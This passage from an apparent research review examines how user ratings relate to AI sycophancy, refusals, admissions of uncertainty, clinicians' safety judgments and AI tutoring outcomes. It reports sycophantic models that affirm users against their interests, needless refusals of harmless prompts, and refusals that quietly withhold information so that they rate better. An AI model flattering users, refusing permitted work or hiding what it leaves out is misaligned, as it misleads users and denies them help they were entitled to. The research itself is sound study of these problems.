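Willingness to repair fell by about 10% among people discussing their own conflict, and by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes. These effects did not change significantly when the response had a warmer, more human tone, or when people were told that a human had written it, although they trusted the supposed human more. People who discount advice because it comes from an AI may therefore still be influenced by it.

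These results are the strongest sign so far that people can prefer the response that serves them worse. But each participant saw only one kind of response, so the ratings aren't comparisons, and contrast with an alternative response can't explain them. In the live chat, participants also judged a whole conversation rather than a single turn.

Cheng and colleagues measured harm mainly through the intentions participants stated right after the advice. An exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person came closest to measuring behaviour. Of those given non-affirming advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given affirming advice. We don't know how many people with real conflicts went on to apologise, or whether it helped. An apology is also only appropriate if the person did something wrong. Reddit users had judged that the person was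 in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had heard the other side of the real conflicts.

### Was affirmation the cause?

The experiments had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral responses, but found that people often read them as approval. Part of the gap between the two groups could therefore come from disapproval making people more contrite, rather than from affirmation making them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, add that the design can't show whether people who get affirming advice end up worse off than if they had not asked an AI.

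A later result suggests that the choice of baseline matters. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral AI by using a second model to remove validating language from the AI's responses. In an experiment with 1,099 people about conflicts, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not lead participants to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because willingness to apologise is a different measure from blame and perspective-taking.

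*Science* has also published an exchange of letters. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The imperfect baseline makes the 49% figure harder to interpret, since a friend and a stranger on the internet would affirm people at different rates. It doesn't affect the three experiments, which compared AI responses with one another.

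### Three weeks of agreement

A single conversation can't show whether people tire of flattery or start to notice its downsides. In the longest of their experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal matters with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and the rest were a control group with no AI. The researchers chose topics where agreement might be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

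Across the three weeks, people rated conversations with the sycophantic AI as more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging AI. They also felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on its advice. They felt increasingly understood by it, although it had no memory between sessions.

By the end, those with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This satisfaction is self-reported, but it is an outcome rather than a rating of the AI. The group with the sycophantic AI did not spend less time with other people. They also did not feel any more understood by them, although support from humans often has that kind of benefit.

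The loss of satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure. They found no difference between the three AIs in how happy people generally felt. Still, few studies measure both ratings and a later outcome, and in this one the two conflicted. Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised people's standards, because the drop in satisfaction was associated with how close the AI came to making people feel as understood as other humans did.

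Another of their experiments resembles a preference comparison more closely. They had 500 people chat briefly with all three AIs, without labels, and choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging AI more often praised its objectivity.

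This suggests that ratings depend on how the question is worded. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for boosting their self-esteem, but not significantly higher for practical advice or new perspectives. So people may be able to tell comfort from useful advice when a survey asks about each separately, whereas a single choice of the "better" response combines the two.

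### More candid or more flattering than usual

Today's models already agree with people a lot, so it matters whether ratings would push them to agree more. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to create four versions of one model: accuracy-first, default, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. All four had similar general knowledge, but when a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up with the right one 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

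They then had 200 people each talk with one of the four versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions didn't score significantly better than the default on any of these.

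People may not have been undervaluing anything. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the participants had little use for the model's greater accuracy. In a second study, 198 other people drafted emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. The final emails were about equally good in all groups. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accuracy-first group scored 0.03 points above the default group, well within the margin of error. Writing the emails may have been too easy for frank feedback to matter. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues on a technical task, in which a sycophantic assistant could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions.

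The instructions may have made the accuracy-first version colder as well as more candid, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the AI's disagreement or its delivery. If they disliked the delivery, developers could make candour more popular without making the AI less accurate.

People can also rate the less flattering model higher. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Depending on the task, they then chatted with an ordinary AI or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without chatting.

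Even the ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chat. On tasks with a correct answer, the chat also made people more accurate. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had predicted that the AI would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it, while still learning from the facts and arguments that come with it.

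The more sycophantic AI mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, and it did not bring people significantly closer together. Participants also rated it only very slightly lower than the ordinary AI on five-point scales, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment.

The two studies are consistent. Ratings fell when a model was much more candid than usual, but did not rise when it was more sycophantic than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation people like best. If so, training on ratings would tend to keep models about as agreeable as they are now, whether or not that is good for users, rather than make them ever more flattering. Neither study tested a more candid model on a task where people clearly needed candour.

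### Thumbs up for conversations that may do harm

Experiments like these use tasks that researchers have chosen. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead looked at real conversations with Claude for signs of what they call disempowerment. An AI classifier flagged conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it declared a user's partner "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

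Among over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held across all kinds of topics.

The classifier also flagged signs that the harm had already happened. When users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs, the share of thumbs up was well below average. Some of these users had sent a message written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to hold a false belief, the share was still above average.

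The low ratings look a bit like hindsight ratings, since some of these users had already seen the consequences when they gave them. However, the classifier often used expressions of regret as one of the signs for identifying these cases, so we should expect low ratings partly because of how it selected them. The high ratings for false beliefs are harder to dismiss. A user who still believes something false has no reason to be dissatisfied, and asking again later won't help unless they have discovered the mistake.

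The data also don't include ratings of other responses Claude could have given, so a user who liked a response might have liked a more careful one even more. And the people who give a thumbs up or down are a small, self-selected group who may differ from other users.

### What the reward model learned

Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test whether user approval of these conversations means that training rewards them. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead an AI to give a disempowering response, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. For each, they generated 32 responses and had another model label the disempowering ones. They then used a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, to select among them.

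The rate of disempowering responses hardly changed as N increased, although a learned preference for or against them should have shown up more strongly. Tests with two artificial reward models, one that always picked a disempowering response when it could and one that always avoided them, showed that the flat result wasn't due to a lack of alternatives.

Users gave the flagged conversations more approval, but the reward model did not show a matching preference. This is a problem for the simple argument that users like flattery, reward models learn what users like, and training therefore produces flattery. One reason for the mismatch may be that reward models learn from more than users' approval. The one behind Claude 2, for example, combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness, and developers now also train models on material based on written principles. These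 other sources can offset a bias towards flattery, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes what can happen when their influence weakens.

But a reward model that scores disempowering responses the same as others won't train a model out of giving them. The average could be flat even if the reward model scored disempowering responses higher on some prompts and lower on others, much as Shapira and colleagues found for agreement with false claims. The grader also sometimes labelled very similar responses differently, and this noise could have hidden a modest trend. And because the researchers picked prompts especially likely to produce disempowering responses, the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

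## Declining a request and expressing caution

Users enjoy flattery, whereas caution usually denies them something straight away. For example, someone might ask an AI how to recover deleted messages from a phone. A refusal protects their partner if they want to read the partner's private messages, but it protects nobody if they are trying to rescue their own family photos.

An AI can also answer but say it is unsure, or tell the user to see a professional such as a doctor. The later benefit then normally goes to the user, who may check a doubtful answer before acting on it or get treatment sooner. But these warnings, like refusals, can be unnecessary. An AI that recommends a doctor for every mild cold wastes people's time, and they may start to skip its warnings.

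Even a user with perfect foresight may give a refusal a low rating if it protects only someone else, such as the partner, and a hindsight rating wouldn't change that. Developers who want the AI to refuse have to bring the partner's interests into training some other way, for example by instructing hired annotators to consider them.

### Votes on refusals

Visitors to Chatbot Arena have voted on thousands of refusals. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 single-turn comparisons from the site. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest. The labels include ethical refusals, technical refusals and disclaimers. An ethical refusal declines because the request seems harmful, illegal or inappropriate. A technical refusal declines because the model lacks some ability or information, such as today's gold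 price. A disclaimer raises one of these concerns but still answers.

In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch also had two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the same pairs. AI judges declare far fewer ties than people do, so the last three columns of the table compare them by wins per 100 losses.

| Type of response | Users: won | Users: lost | Users: tied | Users: wins per 100 losses | GPT-4o: wins per 100 losses | Llama 3 70B: wins per 100 losses |
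|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal or disclaimer | 36% | 33% | 31% | 109 | 105 | 109 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 112 | 101 | 100 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 77 | 91 | 83 |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 35 | 45 | 37 |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 16 | 62 | 46 |

Ethical refusals did worst with users, winning only 4% of the time against a response with no refusal or disclaimer. The AI judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than users did, but this was not true of technical refusals. After adjusting for features such as length, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

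Pasch suggests that safety training has taught AI judges to treat an ethical refusal as good behaviour, while users may feel that the model is lecturing them. Unlike the AI judges, the users who voted had also asked for what the model refused. The gap between their verdicts doesn't show that AI judges foresee harm better, and Pasch takes no position on whose verdicts are right.

The models in these votes are old, but the style of refusal that users liked least is still common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used an AI judge to classify 3,200 responses by their reasons for refusing, and most of the models tested gave ethical reasons.

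### Refusals that protect nobody

Many of these low ratings may be deserved, because some refusals prevent no harm. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. About 70% of the ethical refusals were to prompts that the tool did not flag, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

Voters were harder on refusals of unflagged prompts, which won 7% of the time and lost 55%, than on refusals of flagged prompts, which won 11% and lost 43%. If we ignore ties and apply the Bradley–Terry formula, the average refusal scores roughly 2 points below its rival on unflagged prompts and 1.3 points below on flagged ones. A reward model trained only on these votes would probably penalise refusals in both cases, though less when the request is plainly harmful. However, the tool's flags are only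 a rough guide to which refusals were right.

Safety training often makes models refuse more harmless prompts as they become safer on harmful ones, as Kim and Kumar (2026) note in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, looked for needless refusals by asking models to repeat neutral Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Users' low ratings of refusals help correct the tendency to refuse needlessly, and a developer who simply discounted those ratings would lose that correction.

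Refusals also make some users leave, although fewer than a simple count suggests. A model's responses are partly random, so it may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to estimate the effect of refusals. Thirteen samples, each covering one model on one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

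For one model, Koala-13B, the raw gap between users who were refused and other users was 21 points, but it shrank to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the prompts. People who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the response. Arena votes avoid this problem because both responses answer the same prompt.

Continuing a conversation after a refusal isn't evidence that the user was satisfied with it, either. In a sample of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. And when someone with a harmful request gives up and leaves, the refusal may have worked as intended.

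### How the refusal is worded

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how much the style of a refusal matters. Each of 480 participants put eight neutral-sounding queries to a chatbot and rated the responses, which GPT-4o had written in advance. Before each query, participants read a motive to imagine having. For example, someone asking how to make fire without matches was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence. Half of the responses complied fully, and the rest each used one of four refusal styles. The table shows how much the ratings for each style differed from those for full compliance, in points on a seven-point scale.

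| Style of refusal | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal: declines without a reason | −3.68 | −2.36 | −3.45 | +2.85 |
| Explanation: declines and gives a reason | −3.08 | −1.45 | −2.68 | +2.31 |
| Redirection: declines but offers something related | −2.79 | −1.71 | −2.74 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance: gives only general information, without saying so | −1.42 | −0.62 | −1.41 | +1.11 |

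Participants saw one response at a time, so these low ratings cannot be due to comparison with a more helpful response. Refusals that included an explanation were rated slightly higher. In Chatbot Arena, longer ethical refusals also won more often than shorter ones, and Pasch suggests that they are longer partly because they give reasons and alternatives.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it withholds dangerous details and annoys people least. But these responses are designed to look cooperative without mentioning that they leave anything out. A user with an innocent purpose could get a vague answer without knowing that a fuller one exists. Participants did rate these responses as less compliant than full answers, so they noticed some of the difference. Still, part of the style's popularity may come from hiding a drawback that users discover only later, if at all.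 This resembles the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe, in which a model earns a better rating by hiding a shortcoming.

The imagined motive had little effect on the ratings overall. Zheng and colleagues conclude from a regression that people given a malicious motive to imagine reacted worse to refusals than people given a benign one. But the regression also includes a separate penalty for responses that didn't suit the motive, such as refusing the camper. With that penalty included, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points for a benign motive and about 3 points for a malicious one. So people strongly disliked even refusals that would have protected someone else, though somewhat less than needless ones, much as Arena voters did. The participants were only imagining their motives, and someone who really wanted to destroy evidence might dislike a refusal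 more.

Zheng and colleagues then had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same styles. When the motive was malicious, several ranked direct refusal first, although participants liked it least. They often ranked partial compliance, the participants' favourite, below the other refusals. The reward models' rankings also differed. On a separate set of openly harmful queries, two reward models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

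It is therefore hard to predict from users' ratings alone how training will affect refusals. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions gave some appropriate refusals low scores, but a reward model trained on other data can give the bluntest refusal the highest score.

### Admitting uncertainty

Technical disclaimers are the responses in Chatbot Arena most like an admission of uncertainty. For example, a model might say it can't be sure of Real Madrid's weekend line-up, then suggest a likely one. Such responses won 30% of users' votes overall, but only 25% against a response with no refusal or disclaimer. After adjusting for length and other features, Pasch found that a technical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 21 for a technical refusal.

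This could mean that voters prefer a confident guess to one that admits uncertainty, even when the admission would save them from a mistake. But a stock phrase such as "as an AI language model" doesn't tell the reader how likely the answer is to be wrong, so voters lose nothing by marking it down. The votes don't record which answers were wrong, so a study would have to check this to separate useful disclaimers from useless ones.

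### What clinicians choose and what they consider safe

Misplaced confidence in a medical answer can hurt someone, and clinicians should be better than most raters at noticing it. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians' choices reflect safety. They used MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare two AI answers to a medical question without knowing which models wrote them. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons across 13 models. The clinicians also used a simple rubric to score answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score on either of these means the answer could mislead or endanger a patient.

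For 5,168 comparisons with complete data, Elhassan and colleagues checked how the same clinician had scored the chosen and rejected answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored worse | Scored the same | Scored better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

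Elhassan and colleagues conclude that 39–46% of votes carry no positive safety signal, depending on the criterion. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the criteria. They consider preference a poor proxy for safety.

Clinicians don't contradict themselves by preferring one of two answers that seem equally safe, because they have to choose on other grounds, and clarity is a reasonable one. When the harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time. When the scores for handling uncertainty differed, they chose the better-scoring answer equally often, so they don't seem to have marked answers down for being suitably unsure.

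The agreement between the choices and the scores may be overstated, because a clinician who liked an answer may have scored it generously on everything. Clinicians also made both judgments immediately. A dangerous mistake that a clinician missed would affect neither, and nobody measured what happened to patients.

Elhassan and colleagues next asked which features best predicted the clinicians' choices. Their measure, pseudo-R², is 0 when the features predict no better than a coin toss and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness alone reached 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, reached 0.588. They take this as a sign that presentation slightly outweighs safety.

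That reading depends on which features count as surface features. An incomplete medical answer may omit the symptom that should send someone to hospital, so completeness is partly a matter of safety. All the features together reached only 0.731, far less than the sum of the two groups' scores, so the groups largely carry the same information.

Software searched the answers for refusals and for escalation, meaning advice to seek further or more urgent care. These cues barely helped to predict the clinicians' votes (pseudo-R² = 0.0002). If clinicians routinely marked down caution, cautious answers would have lost more often and the cues would have predicted the votes better. This is evidence against the idea that all raters simply penalise caution.

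The tiny number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the responses contained little caution to rate. The software found each cue in roughly 1–7% of responses, depending on how Elhassan and colleagues grouped them. A feature this rare can't explain much of the variation across all votes, even if it often decides the comparisons in which it appears. Models didn't become noticeably more cautious on harder cases either. When the case description was long, the share of negative harmlessness scores rose from 22% to 37%, but refusals and escalation each stayed below 2%. The raters were also clinicians, who may not mind an answer that sends a patient to a clinician, though the patient might.

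Comparing whole models is less informative because it shows no consistent conflict between preference and safety. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, got a negative harmlessness score 18.0% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, second from last in preference, got one only 6.8% of the time. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred model, got one only 7.2% of the time.

One of the study's charts gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the figures listed for 12 models give about −0.06, which is practically no relationship. Preferred models tended to be more accurate among short responses (a correlation of 0.62) but not among long ones (0.01). The models also faced different tasks, so a model's failure rate depends partly on how hard its questions were. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, on which 87% of responses failed for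 accuracy, while others never saw an image.

Elhassan and colleagues also propose a ranking that gives safety more weight. When a clinician preferred one answer but scored the other higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers switched the vote to the higher-scoring answer. They then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Several more conservative models moved up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down. Because the tasks differed, the researchers do not present the result as a definitive safety ranking.

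At the contradiction rates in the table, this rule would flip at most about 6% of votes. It doesn't change ties, and it could overturn a vote for the more accurate answer if the other one scored higher for harmlessness. It also adds no information about consequences, since it replaces one immediate judgment with another by the same person. Flipping votes can stop a polished answer from winning when the clinician noticed a danger in it, but it can't credit an answer for a benefit the clinician didn't foresee.

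## Direct answers, hints and what learners can do afterwards

The harm that a refusal prevented is hard to observe, but researchers can test the delayed benefit of teaching more directly by taking the help away and seeing what the learner can do alone. Several trials of AI tutors have done this, so the evidence on hints includes outcome measures that are mostly missing for disagreement and refusals.

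### Doing well with help and doing well without it

Learners' performance with help and their performance after it is removed can move in opposite directions. Microsoft (2025) reviews research on AI in formal education. It notes that people first explored the benefits of language models in industry, mainly as productivity gains, and that educators have different priorities. An accountant who gets a formula from an AI may never need to derive it. A student's answer, however, has little value in itself because the teacher already knows it.

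Conditions that slow learners down during practice can help them later. The psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call these "desirable difficulties". Examples are spreading practice over several days, mixing different kinds of problem, and trying to recall a fact before looking it up. Recalling something tends to strengthen memory more than reading it again, and mixed problems make learners practise choosing a method as well as applying it. In the jacket example, response B leaves the student to work out that 75% of the old price remains and what to do with that figure, which is a desirable difficulty only if the student can manage both steps.

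Manu Kapur's research on "productive failure" suggests that even unsuccessful attempts can be useful. In two randomised studies, some students tried to solve problems about a new mathematical idea before their lesson on it, while others had the lesson first. Both groups learned the procedure well, but those who tried the problems first understood the idea better and were better at applying it to unfamiliar problems. However, they also got a lesson afterwards, which an AI that gives hints and never explains anything would leave out.

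Complete beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from trying to solve problems alone. John Sweller and other researchers attribute this to limited working memory, because a novice searching for a method has little attention left to notice why it works. The advantage shrinks as learners gain knowledge, and it can reverse. Response A includes a line of working, so it might be better for a student who has never seen this kind of problem.

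In one experiment, people who practised without help learned little. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), Pardos and Bhandari compared help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors and no help, with 274 participants across four areas of mathematics. The learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with no help.

### One chatbot that answers and another that hints

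The best-known trial comparing direct answers with hints took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describe four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised it and took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

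The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Control classes had their textbook and notes. Other classes also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, which usually gave the solution when asked. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to ask for the student's work, give small hints and never provide the full solution.

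The table gives scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot.

| Group | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did more than twice as well as the control group in practice, but no better in the exam. A simpler comparison of exam scores between the GPT Tutor and control groups puts GPT Tutor's effect between −3.0 and +1.8 points, so a large gain is unlikely.

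The chatbots differed in more than whether they withheld the solution. GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. GPT Base had neither, and when the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Its users might have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it.

Bastani and colleagues think copying is the more likely cause. On problems where GPT Base made more logical errors, students got lower practice scores but did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problems. If they had learned the faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on the exam too. Students with GPT Base also usually began by asking for the answer or pasting in the question.

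Neither group accurately judged how its chatbot had affected its exam performance. In a survey straight after each exam, students with GPT Base did not report learning less or doing worse than the control group, although they had done worse. Students with GPT Tutor rated their performance higher than the control group rated its own, although the two groups' results were about the same. Asking students how much a chatbot had taught them would have hidden the harm from GPT Base and overstated the benefit of GPT Tutor.

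Students surveyed did not seem to resent hints, however. Those with GPT Tutor rated the practice session as significantly more useful for the exam than the control group did, while those with GPT Base did not. The GPT Tutor group was also willing to give up 3.7 more minutes of exam time for AI help than the control group, compared with 2.2 more minutes for the GPT Base group. GPT Tutor's accuracy may explain some of its appeal. No student tried both chatbots, so the survey doesn't show which one students would have chosen.

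### When the answers are correct

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a set of problems, and could get each solution just by typing "answer?". The AI had the correct solutions, so wrong answers from it cannot explain the results. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

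| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members. When the researchers repeated the experiment and excluded people based on an unaided pretest, the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, although it was significant in the reading experiment.

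In the repeat, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Asking for hints was therefore associated with avoiding the loss, as in Turkey, but not with any gain over practising without AI.

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so some of the gap between hint seekers and answer seekers could reflect what kind of person asks for a hint. The results of the remaining 12% suggest that such differences matter. These people said they had not used the AI at all, so they had practised much as the control group had, yet they solved 89% of the problems. Their pretest scores had not been significantly different.

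It is also unclear how much of the loss was a loss of skill. Everyone in the analysis of the second experiment had already solved at least one simple fraction problem unaided. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They tested people immediately, and that feeling might fade by the next morning.

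Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who used AI while learning a programming skill, so lower scores are easier to interpret as a failure to learn. According to the summary in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), learners who delegated the coding to the AI scored 17% lower on comprehension, while those who asked it about concepts scored above 65%. Liu and colleagues list this among studies with small samples, and the learners who asked about concepts may have been more curious to begin with. But the result suggests that direct explanations need not harm learning if learners still do the part of the task they are trying to learn.

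### Hints that students don't use

A hint helps only if the student responds to it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested this over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, using Khanmigo, the education platform Khan Academy's AI tutor, which withholds answers and asks guiding questions. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during the daily remedial maths sessions that struggling students already attended. The other grades continued their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software.

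Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term on the district's maths test, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. The estimate was 0.02 in the first year, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more. The implied gain for a student who took part throughout the second year is 0.14 standard deviations.

These gains are small but useful, given that the software costs about $15 per student per year. But little evidence suggests that they came from the hints, because the gain per hour of practice was in the range that earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

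Detailed records from the second year show that students made little use of Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it, the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About 39% of messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote to it.

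Students who chatted more with Khanmigo did slightly better on the test, but this link disappeared once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for how many skills each student had mastered. The chats may still have helped, because a tutor should raise scores by helping students master skills. But so few students had real conversations with Khanmigo that the trial provides little evidence about what its hints could achieve.

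The trial also shows how a single-turn comparison could overvalue a hint. A rater may imagine a student who thinks aloud and corrects the mistake, but in these schools the student would often have typed a number or "idk".

Rori, a maths tutor that students in Ghana use through WhatsApp, starts with a hint and provides a worked solution only if the student is still stuck, according to Edtech Insiders' *Balancing the Equation*. In a trial with roughly 1,000 students in eleven schools, those who used Rori for two short sessions a week improved by 0.36 standard deviations more than their peers. That is far more than in Tennessee, but the trial tested the whole programme, and the regular practice may have mattered more than the order of hint and solution.

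### A conversation or a fixed hint

The strongest evidence that the form of a hint matters comes from a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi. After getting the opening question of a study unit wrong, some students always received a fixed hint written in advance for that mistake. Others had a text conversation with a tutor, and the platform randomly chose each time whether the tutor was a human alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

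LearnLM had instructions to guide students with questions and not reveal the answer. A human tutor checked every message before the student saw it, and approved 74% without changes.

| Share of students who succeeded | LearnLM, supervised | Human tutor | Fixed hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
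| First question of the next unit | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

LearnLM's tutoring led the fixed hint by almost 28 percentage points on the repeated question, which student and tutor had just discussed. The lead fell to 10 points on the next unit, which covered a new topic that built on the last one. An evaluator who stopped at the second attempt would have overestimated how much students had learned from the conversation.

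The 10-point lead is still good evidence of a benefit that lasted beyond the conversation. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, since the plausible range runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The LearnLM team puts the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. Because students in the tutoring group alternated between LearnLM and human tutors, the trial could not measure the effect of using either one for months.

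No group was simply given the answer, so the trial compares ways of guiding students and doesn't test guidance against direct answers. It also doesn't show what LearnLM would achieve alone, because supervisors changed some of its messages. The most common reason was pacing, at 44% of edits. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after students had lost patience, or after they had understood and wanted to move on. Part of its success may be due to supervisors who knew when to stop withholding help.

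The students who answered a survey rated the tutoring's helpfulness at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for fixed hints. The later results also favoured the tutoring. But only 27 students responded, which is too few to be confident that the difference in ratings is real.

### The help that ordinary chatbots give

Khanmigo and LearnLM had instructions to teach. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined a GPT-4o-mini chatbot whose only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. It analysed 14,637 of the chatbot's responses to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university.

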